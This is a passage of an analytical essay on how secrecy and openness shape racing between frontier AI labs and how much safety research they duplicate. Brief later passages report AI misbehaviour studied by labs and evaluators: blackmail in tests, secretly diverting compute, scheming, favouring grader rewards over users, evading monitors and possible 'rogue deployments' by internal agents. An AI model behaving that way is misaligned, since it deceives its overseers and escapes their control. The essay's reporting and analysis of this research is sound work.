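Openness may also bring in new competitors. A newcomer to a completely closed industry would have to make every discovery itself, which strongly favours large groups. In an open industry, it can build on everyone else's work and might win by adding the last missing idea. In Gan's example, a fourth lab raises the racing hurdle from 8.3% to 10.6% and increases research to 95% of compute, the most the model allows. That result assumes each lab has its own frontier, so it applies to partial openness, which attracts newcomers but leaves something to race for.

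Secrecy may also make followers give up. Loury's model misses this because, as Doraszelski (2003) explains, a firm's past knowledge doesn't affect its chances in such models, so no firm can be ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied races in which firms can fall behind. A follower dropped out even when its chance of winning was almost as good as the leader's, unless it had some way to jump ahead. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try hardest when the race is close. If these findings hold, publishing the leader's methods would bring discouraged followers back into the race.

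Gan's formulas can be used to check roughly how much a lead reduces racing. Suppose one of the three labs is ahead of two equal rivals. The last two columns show the part of each lab's hurdle that comes from competing for the prize.

| Leader's head start | Leader's chance of winning the prize | Leader's hurdle from the prize | Each follower's hurdle from the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
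| 6 months | 44% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| 12 months | 55% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 18 months | 66% | 5.1% | 6.3% |

The race is most intense when the labs are level, as Harris and Vickers would expect. But a six-month lead, about the size of most measured lags, hardly reduces that intensity. The effect would be larger if arriving first mattered more. With κ twice as high, a six-month lead would reduce the intensity by the same proportion as a year's lead does here.

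This check can't settle the argument, because the labs in Gan's model have to choose one research share and keep it throughout. They can't rush ahead and then pause, as Bostrom wants a leader to be able to do, so the model can't capture the benefit of a secure lead.

Bostrom does not favour secrecy in general. He thinks openness is less risky in the early years, since most of what labs publish then will have spread anyway by the time it matters. He also expects developers to cooperate more easily if they believe they will share in the benefits whoever wins. But an early policy of openness does little to reassure rivals if the lab can reverse it later, as several labs have.

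*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* comes from a writer who once shared Bostrom's worry that openness would lead to an intense race won by someone who cut corners. The essay treats the few people in control of a secret, superhuman AI as a greater danger, since they might use it to take power or to escape the consequences of their own mistakes.

### When sharing doesn't change who wins

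Labs would have little reason to refuse to share if doing so sped everyone up without changing anyone's chance of winning. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, showed that this can happen. He was trying to explain why scientists share their results even though the first to make a discovery gets the credit. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm of sharing.)

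Suppose lab A would need six months on average to find a method, lab B would need a year, and each has a constant chance of success per month. A will be first two times out of three, and the first discovery will come after four months on average. If sharing makes both labs twice as fast, the first discovery will come after two months on average, and A will still be first two times out of three. Strevens proves that the odds also stay the same if sharing brings both labs' discoveries forward by an equal amount of time. Since sharing speeds up both labs without changing their odds of being first, both should be willing to sign an agreement to share everything.

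The result fails when sharing helps one lab more than the other. If B learns so much from A that both now need three months, the first discovery comes even sooner, after a month and a half, but A's chance of winning falls from 67% to 50%. A would do better not to share, and B then has no reason to share either.

*Openness norms in AGI development*, a post that applies this work to advanced AI, argues that the second case is more realistic. Labs differ in what they can gain from an exchange, and the people who run a lab tend to think theirs is the stronger one. Strevens's agreement might still suit them if they didn't know which lab was ahead, but a lab that thinks it is ahead will not sign.

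Exchanging methods may benefit the stronger lab more if it has much more compute, and the smaller lab would then have reason to refuse.

In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) offers another explanation for why scientists share results, one that doesn't require any agreement to share. In his model, a project has several stages, and the first scientist to publish a stage gets the credit for it. A scientist who waits may get a head start on the next stage but risks losing credit for the current one. If early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones, publishing immediately is the better choice.

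The post points out that advanced AI reverses this condition, because most of the reward comes at the end. The labs' retreat from publishing after ChatGPT fits this quite well, since they had more to lose by giving away a method that could help win customers.

### What the disagreement depends on

Gan and the AI Futures Project look at what labs gain by getting ahead, while Bostrom looks at what a lab can do once it is ahead. Publishing methods reduces both, but whether that makes AI development more careful depends mainly on a few facts.

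It is unclear whether a leader with time to spare would use it for safety work, because it could instead extend its lead or release more products. In Harris and Vickers's model, the leader tries harder than its rival, which is a bad sign for safety. Nobody has clear evidence from AI, since no frontier lab has had a long and undisputed lead while it thought its models were dangerous.

It is also unclear whether secrecy produces such a lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were still nearly level in November 2026, after years of declining disclosure. Secrecy seems to give both labs a reason to hurry but little room to slow down. Bostrom's argument applies better to the largest American labs' lead over smaller or Chinese ones, because that lead is several months and publication would help the followers more.

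The risk of new entrants has probably fallen since Bostrom wrote in 2017, because a newcomer that knew every frontier lab's methods would still need compute on a similar scale to compete. The likely new racers are therefore governments and very rich companies. The need for compute also means that publishing methods would shift some of the competition towards chips, where secrecy is less useful and a rival's lead is easier to see.

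The effect of publishing methods depends mostly on how many labs do it. If labs in every country published at once, none could gain much by finding a method first, and a reckless attempt would be hard to hide. If only American labs published, they would lose their reason to race each other on methods but would give their results to foreign rivals. A lab that published alone would be even worse off, because it would give up its head start while its rivals kept theirs.

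## How secrecy about progress changes what rivals do

Economists who model patent races usually assume that each firm knows its position, although real firms often do their research in secret, as Kocourek (2021) points out in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*. Followers can't give up because they are behind unless they know it, so a leader that hides its progress can't discourage them.

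A lab that keeps its methods secret makes a rival's search more expensive. If it also hides its progress, the rival can't easily tell whether the search is worth starting. In the earlier problem with ten candidate solutions, an average search cost $5.5 million. Suppose the method is worth $8 million to the first lab that finds it and $3 million to the second. If lab B knows that lab A has finished, it won't search. If it doesn't know, it will search whenever it thinks it has a better than even chance of being first. When it guesses wrong, it spends an average of $5.5 million repeating lab A's work to find a method worth $3 million to it.

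B can also make the opposite mistake of skipping a search it would have won because it wrongly believes A has finished. But the first mistake is harder to notice. A company can fall behind without realising it, as *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) observes, and it keeps paying for the project in the meantime.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Secrecy about progress also affects how careful labs are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that labs take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

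In the model, each of n labs has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other lab, where e is "enmity", or how much labs mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

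Suppose first that no lab knows how capable any lab is, including itself. If a lab cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the lab would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

A lab that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak labs take the largest risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader has to consider how closely the second lab is following. A rival that trails by Δ can overtake by setting its safety Δ below the leader's. This is worthwhile unless the leader's own safety is at or below Δ/e, so a leader with a close rival has to take large risks to stay in front. (In each case, safety cannot exceed 1.)

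The table applies the formulas to two labs. A high µ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.

| Enmity and range of capability | Labs know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% risk | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

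When labs keep their capabilities private, a dangerous win requires every lab to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. A dangerous win only requires the top two labs to be close in capability when capabilities are public. Adding competitors widens the gap in risk between the two cases. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two labs to five lowers the risk from 5% to 4% if capabilities are private, but raises it from 12% to 27% if they are public.

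Labs are always safest in the first column, where they know the least. Secrecy can't put them there, because a lab has a good idea of what its own models can do. Armstrong and his colleagues thought that labs in 2013 were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. For today's labs, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, and there secrecy sometimes makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and his colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust labs would need for any agreement.

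### How much a small lead matters

In that model, the lab with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If a competitor's capability minus its safety is d higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the race's decisiveness. A competitor with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6.

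Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless small leads are decisive. In the main example, where enmity is high, the safer policy switches from openness to secrecy when m, which measures how decisive small leads are, reaches about 6. Competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart. If they learn that they are level, they are tempted to cut corners, but only weakly when the result depends largely on luck.

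Nobody has measured decisiveness in AI. In Gan's model, a six-month lead brings only a modest advantage, but that is an assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as researchers become surer of what works. If they are right, openness about progress might be safest early on and become riskier towards the end of the race.

The Cold War illustrates the effects of secrecy. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959, and the US built quickly in response. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. However, the US had more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of a hidden lead can explain only the start of the build-up.

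South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, but this is weak evidence that secrecy prevents races, because the country had no close competitor that might have raced. The American atomic bomb is more convincing evidence that secrecy can encourage them, because Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, described his own reasons. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

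### Hiding a breakthrough so that rivals keep looking

A company may want its rivals to repeat work it has already done. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms racing to develop a product. Each can build it slowly with an old technology or look for a new one that would speed up the rest of the work.

Suppose building a product with the old technology takes 21 months on average, while the new technology takes 12 months to find and another four to turn into a product. (The numbers are invented.) Two firms, A and B, both start by looking for the new technology. If A finds it and B learns of it, B's best response is to give up the search and build with the old technology, hoping to be lucky enough to finish before A. If A says nothing, B keeps searching.

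| What A does after its breakthrough | B's chance of winning | Average wait for the first product |
|---|---|---|
| Hides it | 12.5% | 3.5 months |
| Announces it, but not how it works | 16% | 3.4 months |
| Shares the technology | 50% | 2 months |

In this example, hiding a breakthrough mainly wastes the rival's effort. If A hides its success, B spends an average of three months looking for something A already has, but the first product arrives only about four days later than if A had announced its success. Keeping the technology itself secret delays the product by about six weeks.

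A firm in the model can also patent the technology and sell its rival a licence. Kim and Poggi find that firms prefer to hide the technology when the prize is very large and when a rival that finds it independently has a good chance of keeping the right to use it. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier labs, which rarely patent their training methods anyway. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, found that stronger patents don't necessarily make firms disclose more.

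In the model, B learns from an announcement that the technology exists, but this doesn't help B find it. In AI, that knowledge probably would help, and it might also make B more eager to try, as the announcement of o1 did with several of OpenAI's rivals. Openness about progress can therefore cause duplication as well as prevent it, depending on whether rivals respond to news of a success by chasing it or by moving to something else.

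### When two firms will slow down together

In the models so far, nobody can make a deal. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down together without a government making them.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold. If both firms advance as fast as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, there is no risk.

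Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the real, changing risk does. There are three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing, so at a lower hazard both earn more by racing.
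- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. A firm will pace if it expects its rival to do the same, and race if it expects its rival to race.
- Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is stable, because the risk is high enough for a firm to gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

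Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of full-speed work more than triples a firm's own profit and cuts its rival's by two thirds (α = 1.2 and β = 1.1). If both firms work at full speed for a year, each firm's profit rises by only about 10%. The cutoffs are 5% and 60% a year if safety advances at half of full speed, and 2.5% and 30% if it advances at three quarters of full speed. Faster safety progress therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

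Pacing is demanding for the leading firm, which has to stop at some point and let its rival catch up before both continue together. If the firms start too far above the threshold, they keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave them in danger the whole time.

### The lag between internal and public models

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model, after a lag of L. A firm that breaks the arrangement can now race unnoticed for L. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps. With a lag of six months and safety advancing at half speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

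The table uses the same invented profits as before, a constant hazard above the threshold, and a yearly discount rate of 15%.

| Yearly hazard | If progress is visible at once | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Both race | None |
| 6% | Both race or both pace | 2 months |
| 8% | Both race or both pace | 6 months |
| 10% | Both race or both pace | 9 months |
| 20% | Both race or both pace | 24 months |
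| 70% | Both pace | Any |

When the hazard is low, even a short period of secrecy makes cheating worthwhile. Racing is possible however long the secrecy lasts, even at a 70% hazard, so keeping it short makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In this example, if the hazard were 6%, pacing could continue despite a six-week lag, like the one between Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. For a seven-month lag, like GPT-4's, the hazard would have to be about 9% or more. Neither lag includes the months of training, which a rival can't easily observe, so the true lags were longer.

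The model also assumes that an unreleased AI system is harmless and unprofitable. In practice, such a system can cause accidents, which should make secret racing less attractive, but it can also speed up the lab's own research, which should have the opposite effect. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Noticing that a rival has stopped

Two months before that paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a simpler race in which each firm runs at full speed until it stops for good. In the model, only advancing the frontier creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

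If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival made no further progress. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, the first to stop loses ground until its rival finds out, so each would prefer that the other stop first. With a long enough delay, the firms may race until a disaster happens, even though both would have been better off stopping.

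Trust also matters, since each firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In the paper's numerical example, with rates read as yearly, suppose each of two firms thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is reasonable.

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What two reasonable firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | They may stop together or race until disaster |
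| About 7 months to 2.3 years | They always race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | They may stop together, and racing becomes less likely as news gets faster |

Faster news makes things worse at first because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can keep racing until it has proof. If both firms do this, neither stops. Once news is fast enough, a firm can risk stopping first because a reasonable rival will quickly follow. But even with instant news, the chance that two reasonable firms race until disaster could be as high as 30% at this level of trust.

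The firms in the example trust each other very little, each giving the other only an 8% chance of being reasonable, and disaster is very likely, so the exact numbers have little bearing on AI. If each firm put that chance at 50%, faster news would never force them to race.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the paper in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that slowing AI down will require companies to share information about their progress, along with tools to verify it. His conclusion is sensible if the information arrives quickly or the companies already trust each other somewhat, but slow or partial monitoring between companies that deeply distrust each other could do more harm than good.

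### Why these results differ from Armstrong's

In Armstrong's model, labs choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and never find out what the others chose. Information about a rival can frighten a lab into taking risks, but it can't help the lab make a deal, because the labs have no later move in which to reward restraint or punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh also make this point. In their model, firms act over time and can respond to each other, so one firm's restraint can persuade the other to slow down.

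A lab in Armstrong's model learns how capable its rival is, while a firm in *Racing to Ruin* learns whether its rival has stopped. A lab could in principle show that it has stopped without revealing how capable it is, for instance by letting an outsider confirm that it has not started a new training run.

Seeing a rival close behind could give a lab a reason to take risks and also make it easier to notice if that rival slows down. Noticing a slowdown helps only if the labs have some understanding about pace, and the White House Accord doesn't limit speed. Without such an understanding, the static models are probably the better guide, and in those models openness is better only while small leads aren't decisive.

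### Calls for restraint and unreleased models in 2026

Lab leaders have described their situation much as Fudenberg and Koh do. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

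In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

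Two months later, Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates to her. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others suggested keeping future frontier models inside the companies permanently.

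If labs kept their models internal and told nobody what the models could do, the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model would become infinite, and mutual pacing would survive only at very high hazards. An Anthropic spokesperson objected more directly, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills reported that unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

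The labs had revealed some of what these models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had published proofs from an unreleased model of its own. Each company therefore knew that the other had a model much stronger than those it had released, but probably not how strong it was in other fields or how quickly it was improving.

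How rivals react to hidden progress mostly has to be inferred. The leaders have said what they would prefer, but none of them has yet slowed down on the condition that others follow. OpenAI may have brought forward the release of GPT-5.5 because of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had already announced that model. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model is better documented, but MiniMax was reacting to a public release.

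There is no comparable evidence of a lab speeding up because it suspected a rival of hiding a better AI system. Such evidence would be hard to find, since the lab would have little reason to disclose it. The models suggest that the partial knowledge labs now have is enough to make each worry about falling behind, but not enough for either to check whether the other has slowed down.

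## What secrecy and duplication do to safety research

The slowdown Amodei called for would give safety research time to catch up, but labs would waste some of that time if their safety teams repeated each other's work. Secrecy could also hold back safety research by tying up money in duplicated capability research, or by preventing researchers outside the labs from seeing what they need to study. There is good evidence that secrecy shuts out outside researchers, and some evidence that labs repeat each other's safety work. There is almost no evidence that if labs duplicated less research, they would spend the savings on safety.

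### What labs leave unpublished

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects testimony from current and former lab employees. It was written by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

OpenAI employees disagreed about how much of its safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published most of its safety work and "really should do more to get it out there". Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it did publish most of its research on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival. Both could be right. French-Owen saw more people working on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm than on AI systems seeking power, so OpenAI could publish most of its existential risk research and still leave most of its safety work unpublished.

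Gao also warned that his own freedom might not be typical. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution.

Two senior Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other in 2025, gave similar accounts. They said the company lets researchers publish safety work even when this hurts it commercially, but teams weigh a paper's value against the effort of writing it. For Google DeepMind, the essay relies on the Financial Times report about its embargo, in which former researchers also said the company was cautious about papers that made its Gemini models look less safe than rivals.

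This is testimony from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and none of them counted papers. It shows that labs leave some safety work unpublished, but not how much of that work other labs repeat. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which would reduce repetition among labs in the same city but probably not by labs in China.

The essay's author suspects that most unpublished safety work stays unpublished because researchers are busy and a small engineering improvement may not seem worth a paper. But other labs probably need many of the same improvements, so the repeated work could add up to a lot even without deliberate secrecy.

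### Character training

Character training is the part of training that gives a chatbot its personality and values. Shlegeris uses it as a main example of what insiders know and outsiders don't. Labs also train their models to complete difficult tasks, and outsiders can't tell whether this undermines a model's good behaviour without knowing how the lab combines the two kinds of training.

One of Shlegeris's readers disagreed that character training is especially secret, pointing out that OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and that Anthropic has written about its models' characters and worked on an open implementation of the training. But a specification describes the behaviour a lab wants, not the training that produces it. Outsiders can experiment on the open implementation, but they can't tell how closely it resembles the training Anthropic uses for Claude.

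Lab employees also disagree about how much outsiders are missing. Some told Shlegeris that knowing how their companies train models had moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), while others said it had made little difference. Either way, every company with a chatbot has to give it some character, so the labs are almost certainly repeating some of each other's experiments.

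### Why labs do too little safety research

Safety research is close to what economists call a public good. Once a lab publishes a safety method, any other lab can use it, and most of the people it protects are not the first lab's customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that frontier AI companies do too little safety research because they pay large upfront costs while much of the benefit goes to others.

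Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five labs $40 million in accidents and lawsuits. It is worth $200 million to the labs together, but no lab would pay for it alone. If it would instead save each lab $120 million, any of them would be willing to pay for it. But if they expect the developer to publish, each has a reason to wait for another to go first. If they expect secrecy, all five may develop the method separately and spend $500 million in total. None of these sums includes the benefit to the public, which the labs can't charge for.

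Secrecy can increase safety research as well as duplicate it, if a safer model wins customers. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that labs may want a reputation as the only safe company, or a head start in case governments tighten the rules. A commenter objected that this works only for everyday failures. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but each bears only a tiny share of the risk of a global catastrophe and so has little reason to pay to reduce it. The author replied that everyday failures and catastrophic risks are hard to separate. For example, a model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks costs the customer money and is also a warning sign of something worse.

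If the commenter is mostly right, labs gain little commercially by hiding methods that prevent only catastrophes. They may even gain by sharing them because, as Trout points out, a serious accident at one lab would damage the whole industry's reputation.

Labs also have less respectable reasons to keep quiet. A lab that finds a safety method too expensive to use might keep it secret to avoid criticism for not using it. Publishing bad news can also hurt the lab that does it. After Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, much of the press coverage was hostile to Claude, and another commenter on the essay thought this punished the one company that had published such research.

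### Good reasons to withhold safety research

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also turned language models into profitable chatbots, and the profits paid for more capability research. A commenter on the essay said that much of the labs' safety research concerns scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check directly. The same methods can help a lab train a stronger model.

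Other safety research could help attackers. A lab that finds a way round the safeguards of a model already on sale has good reason not to publish the details. A more speculative concern is that models may learn to misbehave from training on papers about how models misbehave. Alex Turner, who named this "self-fulfilling misalignment", suggests removing such papers from the training data rather than having researchers stop publishing them.

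These reasons don't apply equally to every kind of sharing. A lab could tell another lab about a flaw in a safeguard without telling the public. A method that makes models more capable is harder to share, because the lab wants to keep it from its rivals in particular. A lab that withholds research for commercial reasons can also say the research is dangerous, so outsiders often can't tell what its real reason is.

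### Crash data and self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars seem to have a similar problem. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes at length from a study published in April 2025, for which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry. The companies rarely shared crash data, and the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. "The data is the new gold," one said, because the first company to develop a solution would also be the first to reach the market.

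They also described the duplication this caused. One interviewee found it "crazy" how many self-driving cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. But the companies had a reason for secrecy that AI labs share. The way a company collects and labels its data can reveal how it designs its machine learning, so it can't easily share crash records without revealing that too.

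The comparison with self-driving cars probably overstates how much AI labs gain by hiding safety work. A company can't sell rides in a self-driving car until it has shown that the car is safe, so a safety method gets it to market sooner. AI labs have mostly been able to release models without having to show that they are safe. If governments introduce such a requirement, safety methods will become more valuable to labs, which may then spend more on safety research but share less of it.

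Sandhaus and colleagues propose sharing in tiers, in which companies disclose knowledge essential to safety but keep design details to themselves. They also suggest using universities as intermediaries. Both ideas could work for AI incidents and test results, but they would work less well for training methods, because the knowledge needed to make a model safe may also reveal how the lab built it.

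### When repeating safety work is useful

Duplication is less wasteful in safety research than in most capability research, because a false belief that a model is safe can do serious harm. Suppose a test misses a dangerous behaviour one time in five. If a second team devises its own test with the same miss rate and independent errors, both tests will miss the behaviour only one time in 25. Copying the first team's test would add almost nothing, because the copy would miss mostly the same cases.

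OpenAI gives a similar reason for inviting outside testers in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, saying they protect against "self-confirmation". A recent case at Anthropic supports this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A team that only checked Anthropic's arithmetic would have been less likely to raise that possibility.

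Using different methods is also safer than relying on one. If every lab monitored its models in the same way, a model that learned to evade the monitor at one lab could probably evade it at all of them. A team that builds a safety method itself will probably also understand it better than a team that copies it from a paper, and make fewer mistakes when putting it into a product. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that if careful labs keep some of their work to themselves, less careful ones may have to set up their own safety teams, which leaves them with fewer people for capability research.

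Labs that secretly repeat each other's safety work still get varied methods and more experienced staff, but their findings go unconfirmed because they don't see one another's results.

### What labs share with each other

The main channel for private sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". The capabilities of concern include models acting autonomously.

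From what is public, the agreement doesn't appear to cover alignment or control techniques, which are methods for giving models the right goals or limiting the harm if their goals are wrong. Labs could therefore use it to warn each other of a danger and then each look for the remedy separately. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. It is also unclear how binding the agreement is. A commenter on the closed-door essay noted that some industry bodies are powerful and independent, while others are just an easy way to get good publicity.

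OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found, for example, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users do harm. This kind of repetition is useful because each lab ran different tests on models the other had already checked. But the labs exchanged access and results, not training methods, so the exercise did little to stop them from repeating each other's work on fixing the problems. The two companies have also come close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

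Labs also publish some safety research jointly. In 2025, researchers from several organisations, including rival labs, jointly warned that developers might lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive AI, has written several papers with OpenAI. One tested OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A 2026 paper found that during reinforcement learning, models could increasingly favour what they expected their grader to reward over users' instructions. Other labs also use reinforcement learning, so they can look for the same problem without having to discover it themselves.

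### Competition law

Competition law is an obstacle for labs that want to cooperate more closely. It forbids rivals from making certain agreements that limit competition, and some safety agreements resemble them. For instance, a joint promise to pause development looks like a cartel agreeing to cut output. Felstead identifies similar concerns about price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

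The legal position in America has also become less clear. Until 2024, guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers can benefit. That year, Anthropic asked the US government which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop labs from working together, and proposes new laws or official guidance to protect them.

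Antitrust concerns explain the lack of joint commitments better than they explain unpublished research. A lab can publish a safety paper without any agreement with its rivals, and doing so carries little risk of making it look like part of a cartel. Clearer law would probably help labs privately exchange sensitive findings, such as a flaw that would be dangerous to describe in public, but it wouldn't give them a reason to share a method they consider valuable.

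### Where the savings would go

A lab that no longer had to rediscover its rivals' capability methods might not use the freed resources for safety. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 5 for safety and 95 for capabilities, including 20 that repeat other labs' work. If its rivals then publish their methods, the lab can use those 20 units for something else.

| What the lab does with the 20 units | New capability research | Safety research |
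|---|---|---|
| Spends them on duplication, as before | 75 | 5 |
| Spends them all on new capability research | 95 | 5 |
| Divides them in the same proportions as its budget | 94 | 6 |
| Spends them all on safety | 75 | 25 |

Even in the third row, where safety gets its usual share, safety research grows more slowly than new capability research (20% versus 25%). Safety would need at least 1.25 of the 20 units to keep pace.

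A racing lab would probably choose something close to the second row. It was spending only 5 of its 100 units on safety, and getting its rivals' methods for free doesn't make safety more profitable. If every lab published everything immediately, as in Gan's case, the labs might choose the last row instead, but because the race had ended and not because they had saved money.

Labs don't regularly publish what share of their staff or compute goes to safety, so any of this is hard to check. The 5 units match the share Gan assumed in one of his examples. The best-known public figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised a new safety team, Superalignment, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised compute. This is only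 one case, but OpenAI's resources were growing quickly at the time, so a shortage of money can't easily explain it.

Ending duplicated capability research could even leave safety researchers worse off. In the earlier example of twenty approaches, secrecy delayed each discovery by a month and a half, giving safety researchers more time. Sharing safety research doesn't have this drawback, unless the research also improves capabilities. If 2 of the lab's 5 safety units repeat other labs' work, ending that repetition would raise new safety research from 3 units to 5 and leave capability research unchanged. Efforts to improve safety by reducing duplication should therefore start with safety research.

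### What outside evaluators can see

Researchers outside the labs can't study what the labs keep secret, and they have to guess which problems the labs are already working on. They may repeat a lab's unpublished work or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a lab has dealt with it.

METR has had more access than most. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

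Each company could redact its own information and leave the project at any point without the public finding out, though none could veto the report. METR admitted that it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

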